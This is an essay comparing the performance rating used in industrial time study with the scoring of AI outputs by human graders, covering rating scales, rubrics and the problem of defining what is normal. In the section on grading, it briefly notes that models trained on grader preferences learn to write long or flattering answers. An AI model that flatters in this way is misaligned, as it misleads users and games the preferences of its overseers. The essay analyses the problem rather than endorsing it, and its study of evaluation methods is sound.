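# Rating workers against a normal pace in time study, and what it teaches about calibrating human graders of AI outputs

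## What did time study observers rate, and why compare them with graders of AI outputs?

Time study is an industrial engineering technique for deciding how long a job ought to take. An observer times a worker with a stopwatch over many repetitions of the job and turns the readings into a standard, which the employer uses for planning, costing and often pay. To set the standard, the observer judges how fast the worker was going compared with a "normal" pace, records this as a percentage, and adjusts the measured time by it. Engineers call this judgement performance rating, or pace rating. *Z94.17*, a glossary of work measurement from the Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers (IISE), defines it as an analyst's evaluation of a worker against "a concept of normal performance".

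Time study observers could measure time with a watch, but they had no instrument for measuring normal pace, so they relied on their own idea of it. Martin (1961), in *Standard data from work-factor predetermined times*, a thesis on ways of setting time standards, quotes a textbook definition in which the engineer compares the worker with the engineer's "own concept of proper performance".

People who grade the outputs of AI models are in a similar position. They score each answer against a standard that is partly written down and largely in their heads, and they disagree with one another. Industrial engineers dealt with this problem for decades, when workers' wages depended on the ratings, and they left a record of errors and attempted fixes. No published work appears to compare the two practices at length, so we have to argue the parallel point by point, and it fails in places.

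### Why the stopwatch was not enough

By what Martin calls a conservative estimate, the best worker in a large random sample is more than twice as effective as the worst. A standard time based only on stopwatch readings would therefore depend on which worker was timed. Taking more readings of the same worker doesn't solve this problem. Martin's guide to sample sizes calls for 60 observations of a half-minute job, but if the worker is slow, 60 readings will only give a very precise average of that slow pace.

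Workers also had reasons to go slowly on purpose. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who began timing jobs with a stopwatch in the 1880s, called this "soldiering". In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1911) describes timing an energetic labourer who walked to and from work at three to four miles an hour. On the job, the man pushed a loaded wheelbarrow at a good pace, even uphill, but walked back with it empty at about one mile an hour. Taylor thought this was perfectly rational, because employers had a fixed idea of what a class of worker should earn in a day, and a man who showed that he could do more would sooner or later have to do more for little or no extra pay.

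Taylor used the example of two men he called Smart and Honest to show how timing could reward the pretence. Both get the same new job, which takes one hour at full speed. Smart spends four hours on it and Honest an hour and a half, and the firm records those times as their standards. Under a bonus plan common at the time, a worker who beat his recorded time received a third of the wages saved as a bonus. When both men later do the job in an hour, at a base wage of 20 cents an hour, Smart earns 40 cents and Honest about 23.

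*Choosing The Right Performance Rating Method* (Ahmad, Abu Bakar and colleagues, 2026) still lists among the limits of time study that workers may behave differently when an observer is present.

### From observed time to standard time

The observer first splits the job into short elements, each with a clear beginning and end, partly because only some of the job can be rated. If a machine runs at constant speed, the time it takes doesn't depend on the worker's pace, and Martin calls it a "fatal mistake" to rate it at anything other than 100%. The observer rates the hand work while watching it. Martin warns against starting with an idea of what the standard ought to be and working back to whatever rating will produce it.

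The rest is arithmetic. Ahmad and colleagues give the two formulas:

normal time = observed time × rating

standard time = normal time ÷ (1 − allowance)

Suppose a worker takes 0.50 minutes on average to finish a piece, and the observer judges the pace to be 113% of normal. Normal time is 0.50 × 1.13 = 0.565 minutes. It is longer than the observed time because somebody working at normal pace would have needed longer. Nobody works without a break, however, so the engineer makes allowances for rest, personal needs and unavoidable delays. If these take 15% of the working time, only 85% is left for the job itself, and standard time is 0.565 ÷ 0.85 = 0.665 minutes. (Some engineers add the percentage to normal time instead, which would give 0.650 here. An allowance of "15%" means little until one knows what it is 15% of.)

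The correction is meant to give the same normal time whichever worker the observer watched, if the rating is right. A slower colleague working at 80% of normal pace would take about 0.706 minutes over the same piece, and 0.706 × 0.80 again gives 0.565. The correction assumes that time falls in exact proportion as pace rises.

An error in the rating carries through to the final result because every later step only multiplies or divides by a fixed number. The table uses the same observed time and allowance, with the firm assumed to pay $20 for an hour's worth of standard output.

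| Rating | Normal time (min) | Standard time (min) | Pieces needed to earn $20 | Pay per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101.7% (10% too low) | 0.509 | 0.598 | 100 | 19.9 cents |
| 113% (correct) | 0.565 | 0.665 | 90 | 22.2 cents |
| 124.3% (10% too high) | 0.622 | 0.731 | 82 | 24.4 cents |

A rating 10% too low takes 10% off the price of every piece, so the worker has to make about 100 pieces to earn what 90 should have paid. A rating 10% too high makes the employer overpay by the same proportion. Misreading the watch matters less, since an error of a hundredth of a minute would shift this standard by only 2%. Martin reports general agreement that a rating system is satisfactory if its errors stay within plus or minus 5%. Even that tolerance lets the hourly target in this example range from about 86 to 95 pieces.

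### What Taylor did, and who added rating

Taylor's description of time study in *Shop Management* has no rating step, although accounts of the method often credit him with the whole procedure.

Taylor dates his start in time study to 1883, when he was foreman of the machine shop at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia. Until then the firm had set piece prices by searching the records of earlier jobs and guessing. Taylor timed the elements of each kind of work and added up their times to find the quickest time for a whole job. He wrote that perhaps the greatest difficulty was that "no two men work at exactly the same speed", so he preferred to time only "first-class men" working at their best, and he advised paying them extra during the timing. By a first-class pace he meant one that a good man could keep up for years without injury to his health, and he believed it came to between two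 and four times what the average man actually did.

Taylor's method includes percentages, which may be why later readers have taken it for rating. One kind covered rest and delay. In his worked example of men digging earth and wheeling it away in barrows, he added up the timed elements to get a net time per barrow, then compared it with the gross time per barrow over the whole period. The difference was about 27%. This figure came from measured times, so nobody had to judge how fast the men were working.

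Another percentage expressed how far an average man fell short of a first-class one. Taylor thought this "a simple matter" to determine once he had the best time, and he used it to decide how hard to make the daily task. A sample instruction card gives 65 minutes as the proper time for a job and 108 minutes as the time that earns a bonus on the first attempt. He would aim at the highest standard in a good labour market such as Philadelphia, and perhaps somewhat lower in a small country town. In each case Taylor was deciding what to ask of a workforce, not recording how fast the man being timed was moving.

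Taylor's fuller list of steps, which Martin reprints, follows the same pattern. The analyst watches several skilled workmen, picks the quickest and best way of making each movement, and adds percentages to cover delays, rest and a good workman's unfamiliarity with a new job.

The procedure still relied on judgement, because somebody had to decide who counted as first-class and whether he was working at his best. If a man held back and the observer missed it, his slowness went into the standard, and the note sheet Taylor describes has no place for correcting it.

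Explicit rating came more than thirty years after stopwatch timing, with Charles Bedaux, a French-born consultant who built his system in the United States in the 1910s. *Scientific management at work* (Weatherburn, 2014) traces how Bedaux developed Taylor's element times into a unit of work called the B. Each B combined a fraction of a minute of work with a fraction of a minute of rest, in proportions that varied with the strain of the job, and 60 Bs an hour counted as normal performance. Historians credit Bedaux with making pace assessment a regular part of time study, though they still argue over how original he was. Ahmad and colleagues date the Westinghouse system, developed at the American electrical manufacturer of that name, to 1927. Its observers scored skill, effort, conditions and consistency, whereas Bedaux's engineers had judged pace.

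One clear advantage of rating over Taylor's way of working was that it recorded the observer's judgement on the sheet as a number, which other people could check.

### What graders of AI outputs do

Graders of AI outputs may be contractors, specialists such as doctors or programmers, or the developer's own staff. They usually see a prompt and the model's response, but sometimes they see two responses side by side or a long record of the steps an AI agent took to carry out a task. They may also have a reference answer or a rubric (a written list of criteria, often with points attached). Graders then give a score on a scale, a pass or fail, or a preference for one response over another. They judge quality and, in many assignments, behaviour, such as whether the model misled the user or helped with a request it should have refused.

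Developers use these judgements to compare models and to decide whether a new one is fit for release. They also use them in training. A common method is to collect many preferences, fit a second model that predicts which response people would prefer, and then adjust the first model until its responses score well on that prediction. If the graders share a weakness for long or flattering answers, the trained model tends to write them. Developers also use human scores to check model graders, the AI models that now score outputs in volumes no human staff could read. The check measures how well a model grader matches people, so a model grader that repeats an error the people share will score better for it.

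Like a time study observer, a grader of AI outputs turns a private sense of "good" into a number that other people build on without seeing how it was reached. The two jobs differ in other ways, some of which make grading harder.

The observer corrected a physical measurement, the time on the watch. If the rating was poor, the recorded 0.50 minutes was still available, and a second observer could rate the same worker again. A grader usually has no such measurement to correct, so the score is all there is. Pace is also one quantity, whereas a good answer has to be correct, clear, complete and safe, and two graders may weigh these differently without either being mistaken. But a written response doesn't change, so any number of graders can read it a year later, while an observer without a film camera could see each performance only once.

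An error in a time study rating always carries over in full to the wage standard, but the effect of a grader's error on a comparison of models depends on which graders scored which models. Suppose a strict grader gives model A an average of 74 out of 100, and a generous grader, who scores everything 10% higher, gives model B 77. The strict grader would have given model B 70, so the published order is backwards. If both graders had scored both models, the generous grader would have raised both averages by the same proportion, and the order would have been correct. Asking graders which of two responses they prefer avoids this problem, since a grader who likes everything must still pick one, but it doesn't correct for a grader who picks for the wrong reasons.

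Agreement between graders is evidence of reliability, the degree to which different raters score the same items consistently. It doesn't establish accuracy, which is how close a rating is to a reference value set independently of the rater. If three observers all rate a worker at 115% when the true pace is 100%, they agree perfectly, but each rating is 15 percentage points too high. People tend to use agreement as evidence that scores are good because it is fairly easy to measure.

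Martin distinguished the two when listing what a rating system must achieve. In the thesis, consistency means that errors have the same direction and size each time. Martin considered it of prime importance because it lets a firm ask the same pace of every worker for the same pay. That priority makes sense for a payroll, and a developer who only wants to know which of two models writes better summaries can often accept it too. Consistency is much less reassuring when a developer must decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because a lenient standard that every grader shares will not show up as disagreement.

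## Who decided what a normal pace was?

Employers, engineers, standards bodies and sometimes unions set the normal pace that observers rated against, and they didn't all choose the same one. A rating of 100 in one factory could mean a pace a third faster than a rating of 100 in another.

### From words to demonstrations

The British Standards Institution defined standard performance as "the rate of output which qualified workers will naturally achieve without over exertion". The rate was an average over the working day or shift, for workers who followed the specified method and were motivated to apply themselves. Kirkwood (1978), in *The relationship between work measurement and management accounting in small businesses*, reproduces this definition along with a complaint from another thesis writer, W. G. Allan, that "naturally achieve" and "over exertion" don't define anything. An observer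 watching a man at a lathe can't tell from the definition how much exertion is too much, which is what the man and his employer are most likely to disagree about.

In 1945 United States Steel and the steelworkers' union tried to write the reference into their agreements. Alfred Dybeck, in *Arbitration of Wage Incentives from the Perspective of the Steel Industry*, reports that they defined a fair day's work as the amount a qualified employee can produce "when working at a normal pace" and using his time effectively, where the process doesn't limit the work. This definition depended on what a normal pace was, so the parties tied that to something people could observe, a man walking without a load on smooth, level ground at three miles an hour.

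Kirkwood cites two textbook authors, Barnes and Whitmore, who thought verbal definitions inadequate and wanted observers to learn the pace by seeing it demonstrated. Some companies demonstrated it with walking, dealing cards or filling a pinboard. These tasks are simple, everyone does them in much the same way, and a trainer can check the demonstration with a watch. Some large companies made their own films.

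A trainee still has to apply the normal pace to other work. *The Principles of Work Study*, an article in the *Journal of the Society of Cosmetic Chemists*, gives three examples of a rating of 60, which meant normal on its scale. A person of normal physique walks on level ground at three miles an hour, pulls a garden roller at two, and pulls it along a winding border, which also takes attention, at one. An observer can check the walking speed with a watch and a measured path, but can't check that way whether two miles an hour is the right figure for the roller, because somebody had to judge how much the load should slow a person down. Most factory jobs require the same kind of judgment.

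### Three scales and two paces

Observers rated pace on several scales. On Bedaux's scale, where 60 was normal, workers on incentive pay would reach 70 to 80, according to Kirkwood. On an American scale, the same two paces were 100 and 133. On the British Standard scale, 0 was no work and 100 was standard performance, which meant the faster of the two paces.

Walking speeds provide a way to compare the scales. *The Principles of Work Study* puts 60 on the Bedaux scale at three miles an hour. R. M. Currie, a British writer on work study whom Kirkwood cites, gave four miles an hour as a demonstration of standard performance, which is 100 on the British scale. If ratings rise in proportion to speed, each mile an hour is worth 20 points on the Bedaux scale, 33⅓ on the American one and 25 on the British one.

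| Walking speed | 60/80 scale | 100/133 scale | British 0/100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mph | 60 | 100 | 75 |
| 3.5 mph | 70 | 117 | 87.5 |
| 4 mph | 80 | 133 | 100 |

To turn an American rating into a British one, multiply it by three quarters.

Suppose a worker finishes a piece in 0.50 minutes, at a pace that matches walking at 3.5 miles an hour. An American observer multiplies by 1.167 and gets 0.583 minutes. A British observer multiplies by 0.875 and gets 0.438. Before any allowance for rest, the first time is equivalent to 103 pieces an hour and the second to 137. Both observers have judged the worker's pace correctly. Their firms can still pay the same, if the American firm pays its base wage for 103 pieces an hour and a third more for 137, and the British firm pays that larger sum for 137. But an employer who used the British time and paid only the American base wage for meeting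 it would get a third more work for the same money.

The scales also used different kinds of reference point. According to *The Principles of Work Study*, a 60 is the lowest rate of working acceptable to management. The British 100 was the rate that motivated workers were expected to achieve.

Some textbook authors based the normal pace on the workforce itself. Kirkwood describes how Niebel, an American textbook writer, set 100 as the average of a large random group of employees. On Niebel's curve about 68% of people fall between 87 and 113, and about 96% between 74 and 126. This definition is less objective than it sounds, because somebody still has to choose the group. It also fits badly with the American 100/133 scale, which treated 133 as the pace workers reach when they have a reason to try. On Niebel's curve 133 is about two and a half standard deviations above the average, and only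 about one person in 180 would reach it. The two can agree only if incentive pay speeds up nearly everyone, and then the average depends on how the firm was paying people when it took the sample.

Even observers who used the same scale had different paces in mind. In 1964 the British researcher B. Moores collected 12,600 ratings from 105 observers, who each judged 24 operations at five speeds. According to Kirkwood, the pace they thought of as 100 varied with a standard deviation of about 10%. Moores later found an average variation of 7% within single companies, with less in some companies than in others. Barnes had advised each company to agree on what standard performance should be in its own factory. Following this advice could help a company's observers agree with each other without bringing them closer to observers at other companies.

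### A rival standard from physiology

Physiologists had another way to decide how much work was reasonable. They could measure the energy a person spent on a task and compare it with what they thought a body could keep up through a working day. In 1970 Moores published a comparison of this method with work study observers' ratings on four arduous operations. To collect the ratings, Moores showed films of the operations to 105 practising observers around the country.

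The two sets of values differed sharply. Physiologists took this to mean that the observers expected too much of workers. The observers replied that they would not change their methods without a better justification for the physiological norms.

The observers had some grounds for their reply, even though the physiologists had instruments and they had only their eyes. The instruments measure energy, but someone still has to decide how much energy an employer may ask for in a day. That depends on how tired a person may reasonably be at the end of a shift, how long the shift lasts and whose body counts as typical. We can also learn little from four heavy jobs about light assembly work, where a worker can go very fast without using much energy. The comparison is still a problem for the observers, because if the British 100 meant a pace that people could keep up without overexertion, then evidence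 about exertion ought to count, and they had no independent evidence to set against it.

### Measurement or bargaining?

Workers' more basic objection was that the employer's engineer was deciding something that ought to be negotiated. Joiner and Kennedy wrote in *Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining* (1942), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin, that few management policies had aroused as much opposition as incentive wages. Workers had formed unions, gone on strike, limited their output and refused to work alongside "pace-setters".

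An official inquiry had already made this argument in detail. After hostile testimony from unions in 1914, the US Commission on Industrial Relations asked Professor Robert Hoxie to investigate scientific management, with one adviser representing employers and another representing labour. Over more than a year, they examined 35 shops and consulting firms. Taylor and other leaders of the movement had named most of the shops as their best, so the findings describe the system in favourable conditions. The Commission's summary, *Scientific Management*, gives conclusions that Hoxie and both advisers accepted.

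They found seventeen sources of variation in time studies, any one of which could greatly change the result, and called the methods and results "the special sport of individual judgment and opinion". They concluded that it was absurd to treat the resulting tasks as objective facts that nobody could properly dispute or bargain over. A worker who thought a task unfair had to prove it against a standard the employer had chosen and presented as scientific. The time study man should have been a wise arbitrator between the two sides, but he usually earned little more than a good mechanic and had little say in how the shop was run.

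Hoxie's team mostly examined tasks set by Taylor's method, because percentage rating had barely begun. Observers later recorded their judgement as a rating, but this did not settle who should choose the normal pace.

Later critics challenged rating directly. William Gomberg, an engineer who worked for the garment workers' union, tested time study's claim to be scientific. The first part of *A Trade Union Analysis of Time Study* (Gomberg, 1955; first published in 1948) sets out what a science of time study would require, and the second compares industrial practice with it. Gomberg thought time study could at best set a range within which the two sides should bargain. Adam Abruzzi, an American industrial engineer writing in the 1950s, distinguished two tasks that rating combines. Estimating how long people take to do a job is a statistical problem, but deciding how long they ought to take is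 an evaluation, which Abruzzi thought the people affected should settle between them.

The choice of a normal pace is a choice about wages, so timing the work with a stopwatch can't show which pace is correct. Suppose a contract pays a bonus in proportion to any work above normal pace, and normal is three miles an hour. Somebody working at the equivalent of four miles an hour earns 33% on top of base pay. If the parties lower normal pace to 2.7 miles an hour, the same work earns 48% on top of base pay.

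According to Dybeck, the steelworkers' union found that it could not live with the three-mile-an-hour definition, and the 1947 agreement dropped it. The parties promised to develop principles for a fair day's work and meanwhile required only that incentive pay be "equitable". When disputes arose, their arbitration board rejected both the company's attempt to bring back an engineering measure of base performance and the union's theory of comparable pay for comparable performance. In 1954 it refused to adopt what it called "a doctrine of engineering infallibility" and looked closely at what people earned. If a scheme that should have paid 25% above the hourly rate soon paid 80 to 100% above it, the board could infer that something had gone wrong without retracing the engineers' calculation. It inferred an error in the other direction when a scheme meant to pay 30% extra paid only 5%.

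Arbitrators elsewhere had to work out what pace the two sides had accepted in practice. Rubin, in *The Arbitration of Incentive Issues*, describes asking each side which other jobs to watch for comparison, and watching all of them when the sides disagreed. The norm on an automobile assembly line differed from the norm on the mechanical floors of a newspaper. Even within one plant, the ratio of work to pay varied with the operation, the supervisor and the shift. Rubin thought an arbitrator should behave "like the chameleon" and take on the standard of each place. His account is strong evidence that normal pace was a convention, because he was a neutral party whose job was to find the standard, and he found a different one at each site.

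### Why engineers kept the convention

Many engineers accepted that judgement was unavoidable. Pigage and Tucker (1954), in *Motion and Time Study*, a bulletin for managers and unions, wrote that no rating method had yet removed it satisfactorily. They asked for one reference throughout a plant, based on something people could observe, and suggested choosing a typical job and a pace for it that both management and labour would accept. It hardly mattered whether that pace was then called 100 or 60.

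This defence is reasonable as far as it goes. A metre is also a convention, and that doesn't make a ruler less useful. If a plant's reference pace is so fast that every standard time is 10% too short, the union can make up the loss by negotiating a base wage about 11% higher. But if one department's times are 10% too short and another's are right, no general wage rate can fix the problem, because any raise that satisfies the first department overpays the second. A shared reference lets people bargain openly about one number instead of fighting over every job.

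Hoxie's inquiry also conceded that time study, under proper direction, promised much more equitable results than the ordinary methods of setting tasks. But it found that the average time study man lacked the knowledge, judgement and tact the work needed.

Engineers also pointed to how seldom workers complained. Kirkwood describes a British project, completed in 1954, that looked at some 12,000 time values covering 1,327 workers in three factories. Workers had challenged very few of the times, and the corrections were small, so the researchers agreed that time study was accurate enough for practical purposes. This shows that the times were tolerable, but not that the reference pace was right, because workers also leave a time alone when it's generous or when they expect to lose the argument.

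The engineers' defence therefore gives a firm good reason to trust them with consistency from job to job, but not with the level of the normal pace, which needed the consent of the people who had to work at it. Some unions got a share in setting that level. Pigage and Tucker mention employee groups that reviewed standards before they took effect, and others whose trained members made the studies jointly with the company's engineers.

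### Who sets the standard for AI outputs?

The developer of an AI model, or a contractor working for it, usually writes the instructions for the people who grade the model's outputs, and in doing so chooses a normal pace. The writer decides what counts as helpful, how much caution is too much, and whether a correct but tactless answer deserves a 3 or a 4. The graders apply those decisions, and the results affect the model's users. A steelworker who disliked a standard had a contract, a grievance procedure and an arbitrator who might come and watch the job. A user who dislikes a model's idea of a good answer can complain or switch to another product, but seldom has a say in the grading instructions.

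Whoever writes the instructions must first decide whether graders should apply somebody else's standard or report their own. Paul Röttger and colleagues named these two options in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), when the typical job was labelling social media posts rather than grading chatbots. In prescriptive labelling, labellers apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whatever they think themselves. In descriptive labelling, they give their own views, and their differences are part of the result. The researchers argued that each approach has its uses and that anyone building a dataset should choose one deliberately.

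Suppose a model writes a joke about a religion and a hundred graders must say whether it is offensive. Under a prescriptive scheme, the guidelines might count a joke as offensive if it mocks believers, but not if it only mocks a doctrine. A grader who finds the joke harmless may still have to mark it offensive. If graders disagree, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap, and a supervisor can look for the fault. Under a descriptive scheme, graders give their own opinions. If forty of them call the joke offensive, that proportion is the finding, and retraining them to agree with the other sixty would destroy the information the developer paid for.

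Time study used both prescriptive and descriptive approaches. The British Standard and the walking demonstrations were prescriptive, because an observer who privately thought four miles an hour was too fast was still supposed to rate it 100. Rubin's approach was closer to descriptive, since he went from plant to plant finding out what pace people there already accepted.

Graders given vague instructions each apply their own standard. If they have to score "helpfulness" from 1 to 5 without being told what a 3 looks like, they are in the same position as a time-study observer given the phrase "without over exertion" and no demonstration. The developer then averages their scores as though everyone had used the same standard. That average reflects neither the developer's policy, which the graders never learned, nor public opinion, since nobody chose the graders to represent the public.

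Which approach is better depends on what the developer wants to know. To find out whether a model follows a rule against giving instructions for making a weapon, the developer needs graders to apply that rule, and their opinions of it are noise. If the question is whether people like a model's tone, the developer needs graders' own reactions and has to decide which people to ask, because the average reaction of programmers in one country may be a poor guide to what retired people want in another. Niebel's average worker raised the same problem. Some developers use experts' ratings as the answer key, which leaves the choice of standard to whoever picks the experts.

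Both schemes can still go wrong if each grader must give exactly one rating. In 2025, Luke Guerdan and colleagues studied what they called "rating indeterminacy", where the criteria allow more than one reasonable reading, so a single careful grader may think two different ratings are both correct. Unlike a disagreement between two people, this can happen to one grader who has no doubts about the answer being rated, because the criterion doesn't settle which rating it should get.

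Suppose a hundred graders must mark a response "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Forty think only "acceptable" is right, ten think only "unacceptable" is right, and fifty think a reasonable person could give either. If the form allows one choice and the fifty tend to give the model the benefit of the doubt, 90 graders choose "acceptable" and 10 choose "unacceptable". If the fifty tend to be cautious, the split is 40 to 60. The majority verdict flips even though the graders' opinions are the same in both cases. If graders could tick every rating they considered reasonable, 90 would tick "acceptable" and 60 would tick "unacceptable", whichever way the fifty lean when forced to choose.

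This matters most when a developer checks a model grader against people. In the lenient version of the example, a model grader that answers "unacceptable" matches only 10 of the 100 human verdicts and looks badly wrong, although 60 of the graders would have accepted that answer. Guerdan and colleagues showed that people and models can resolve such cases differently when they have to pick one rating, which can lead a developer to choose a worse model grader. They recommended asking raters for every rating they think reasonable.

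Some disagreement between graders is legitimate, but some comes from error. If a response gives ten times the safe dose of a medicine, a grader who sincerely marks it accurate is still mistaken. One test is to show graders the fact they may have missed and ask them to rate the response again. Those who overlooked the dose will probably change their rating, while those who weigh bluntness against kindness differently probably won't.

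Different standards were easier to reconcile in time study than they often are in AI grading. An American and a British observer could disagree about what pace to call 100 and still agree about which of two workers was faster, so multiplying by three quarters reconciled their ratings. Suppose two graders compare an answer that is complete but long with one that is short but omits an exception that rarely applies. A grader who cares most about completeness prefers the first, and one who cares most about brevity prefers the second. No conversion factor can reconcile their scores, because they rank the answers in opposite orders. The developer has to decide which grader the model should please, or build a model that asks the user.

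## How did a judgement become a number?

After a firm had chosen its normal pace, each observer had to compare a worker's pace with it and write down a percentage. There were several methods for doing this, which differed in how much observers judged for themselves and how much they looked up in a table. Suppose three observers, each trained in a different method, watch a woman reach for a metal bracket, fit it to a frame and screw it in place. She takes 0.50 minutes on average.

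### Speed rating

In speed rating, the simplest method, an observer watches how fast the worker moves and writes down a single percentage. If the observer writes 105, an observed time of 0.50 minutes becomes a normal time of 0.50 × 1.05 = 0.525 minutes.

The textbook writers Kirkwood cites divide this judgement into two steps. The observer first imagines how fast someone working at a normal pace would do this job, allowing for its difficulty, then compares the worker with that mental picture and puts a number on the difference.

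An observer who rates forty kinds of job needs a separate idea of normal pace for each, and none of these appears on the time sheet. If two observers rate the same worker 105 and 95, a supervisor can't tell from the sheet whether they judged her speed differently or disagreed about how hard the job was.

Ahmad and colleagues say speed rating is quick, cheap and easy to explain to workers and managers. They also warn that it works poorly for jobs with varied motions or much mental effort, because the job itself may make a worker slow.

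### The Westinghouse system

An observer using the Westinghouse system grades skill, effort, conditions and consistency in words, and a table then converts the words into numbers. Managers-Net, a management reference site, gives these values. Each grade of skill and effort except average has two steps.

| Grade | Skill | Effort | Conditions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | +0.15, +0.13 | +0.13, +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
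| Excellent | +0.11, +0.08 | +0.10, +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Good | +0.06, +0.03 | +0.05, +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | −0.05, −0.10 | −0.04, −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Poor | −0.16, −0.22 | −0.12, −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.04 |

Suppose the observer puts the worker's skill at the lower step of "excellent" (+0.08), her effort at the upper step of "good" (+0.05), and everything else at average. Her rating is 1 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 1.13, and normal time is 0.50 × 1.13 = 0.565 minutes.

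The observer no longer has to think of a percentage, but must know what excellent skill and good effort look like in this job. The table sets the value of each grade. Between the lowest and highest grades, skill can move the rating by 37 points, effort by 30, conditions by 13 and consistency by 8. Whoever drew up the table therefore decided how much each factor matters, and that no worker could rate below 50 or above 138.

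Scoring four factors separately lets other people see part of the observer's reasoning. A union representative who thinks the observer overrated the worker's effort can dispute that specific grade. But Ahmad and colleagues point out that every grade still depends on the observer's opinion, so scoring four factors may add bias instead of removing it.

Whether splitting the judgement improves the total depends on how the errors combine. Suppose an observer is typically wrong by 3 points on skill and 3 on effort. If the two errors are unrelated, they sometimes cancel, and the typical error in the total is about 4 points (the square root of 3² + 3²). If the observer likes the look of the worker and marks her up on both, the error is 6 points. Splitting therefore helps only if people judge the parts accurately enough to offset the errors from having more parts. In the bracket job, rating both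 skill and effort one step too high turns 113 into 119, an error of slightly more than 5%, which exceeds the tolerance engineers considered satisfactory.

Skill and effort are also hard to tell apart. NPTEL's *Performance Rating*, a lecture from an Indian online engineering programme, explains that skill grows with experience because familiarity with the work "brings speed, smoothness of motions and freedom from hesitations". Speed is also an obvious sign of effort. If a worker is quick because she has fitted brackets for ten years, an observer may credit her speed twice, once as skill and once as effort.

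The score for conditions has a different weakness. A deduction for poor lighting shortens normal time to estimate how long the worker would have taken in ordinary light. This is reasonable if a lamp failed on the day of the study. But if the lighting is always poor, the deduction gives workers a standard time meant for a better-lit shop. According to Managers-Net, engineers who used this kind of table only sometimes scored conditions and consistency.

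### Objective rating

Marvin Mundel, an American industrial engineer, devised objective rating so that observers would not have to imagine a separate normal pace for each job. The observer compares the worker's speed with one benchmark, such as a film of somebody doing a simple task at normal pace. Lecture slides from EMU, a university in Northern Cyprus, describe the observer as "paying no attention to the job itself" at this stage.

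The observer then allows for the job's difficulty by looking up a percentage for each of six features in a table: how much of the body moves, whether there are foot pedals, how the two hands work together, how closely the eyes must guide the hands, how carefully the worker must handle the material, and how heavy it is. According to Kirkwood, Mundel worked out the percentages by experiment. In the table that Ahmad and colleagues reproduce, moving the arms adds 5% and moderate use of the eyes adds 2%. If the other features add nothing, the difficulty adjustment for the bracket job is 1.07.

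Suppose the observer judges the worker's pace to be 95% of the benchmark. The worker's rating is then 0.95 × 1.07 = 1.017, and normal time is 0.508 minutes. Her hands moved 5% more slowly than those in the film, but the table implies that this job would slow anybody down by slightly more than that, so the 95 doesn't mean she was slow at fitting brackets.

Niebel, the textbook writer, expected observers to be more consistent with this method because they can learn one benchmark thoroughly and all take the difficulty adjustment from the same table. Mundel still thought judgement was central to rating, because somebody has to compare the worker with the film. That comparison is hard when the film shows a man dealing cards and the worker is driving screws.

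Ahmad and colleagues warn that mistakes in the two steps can compound. An observer who is 5% too high on both pace and difficulty ends up more than 10% too high. Choosing the wrong line from the table can cause a larger error. The table adds 18% when both hands do the same work at the same time and nothing when they help each other, so the wrong choice for the bracket job would raise the rating from 1.017 to 1.188. Another engineer can catch this mistake by watching the worker's hands, whereas checking the pace rating of 95 takes a trained sense of pace. A wrong value in the table itself would be harder to catch, because every observer would repeat it.

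The three observers calculated normal times of 0.525, 0.565 and 0.508 minutes. I made up their ratings to illustrate the arithmetic, so they aren't evidence that the methods differ by this much. But checking the arithmetic isn't enough, because all three calculations are correct and the longest time is still 11% above the shortest.

### Scoring formats for AI outputs

Giving an AI output a single overall score is much like speed rating. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), human graders read each response and gave one number for its overall quality, on a scale that went up to 5, 10 or 100. A grader has to imagine a good answer to that particular question, decide how far the response falls short, and express the gap as a number. When graders disagree, you can't tell from their scores which of these steps caused the disagreement.

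Graders may not be able to tell scores apart even when developers have described what each one means. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, describes an attempt to define five levels for each criterion. For some criteria, the levels were so close together that even experts found it hard to score responses accurately, so the developers switched to pass or fail. Observers using the Westinghouse table had to distinguish eleven levels of skill.

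A rubric with weighted criteria is closer to the Westinghouse system. Suppose a user asks how to disinfect a bathroom with bleach, and a grader checks two answers against three criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right dilution | 5 | Yes | No |
| Warns against mixing bleach with ammonia | 3 | No | Yes |
| Is easy to follow | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 5 |

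Answer A wins by 7 to 5. If the developer instead gives 3 points for the dilution and 5 for the warning, answer B wins by 7 to 5, although the grader's judgements haven't changed. So even when two graders agree on every criterion, the ranking can still depend on the developer's weights. The total can also hide a serious fault, since the 7 alone doesn't show that answer A left out a safety warning. A developer could fail any answer that misses an essential criterion, but then one grading mistake can reduce an answer's score to zero.

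The choice of criteria matters too. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators chose the better of two responses for 100 items. Their choices matched the reference answers 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by a Gemini model. Guessing would match about 50% of the time. The same annotators used both sets of rubrics, so a poor rubric can mislead capable graders.

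Objective rating has no close counterpart among these formats. One reason may be that developers usually give competing models the same questions, so a hard question is hard for all of them. Difficulty becomes a problem when models answer different questions, as they do in ordinary use.

### Did splitting the judgement raise agreement?

Grading answers one sentence at a time helped doctors agree about medical facts, but it made them disagree more about relevance. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians graded answers to 100 real patient questions. Each question had one answer from a doctor and two from AI models, and three physicians graded each answer. They graded some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, up to six sentences per answer.

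The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to 0.90 for sentences, while agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32. Agreement on whether the answer explained the risks was low either way. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a grader can check a fact within one sentence, but has to read several sentences together to judge relevance or notice a missing warning.

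The gain on correctness may be less impressive than it looks. The physicians found very few incorrect sentences, and this version of kappa assumes that graders choosing among three ratings would agree a third of the time by chance. Two graders who each marked a random 97% of sentences as correct without reading them would get a kappa of about 0.91.

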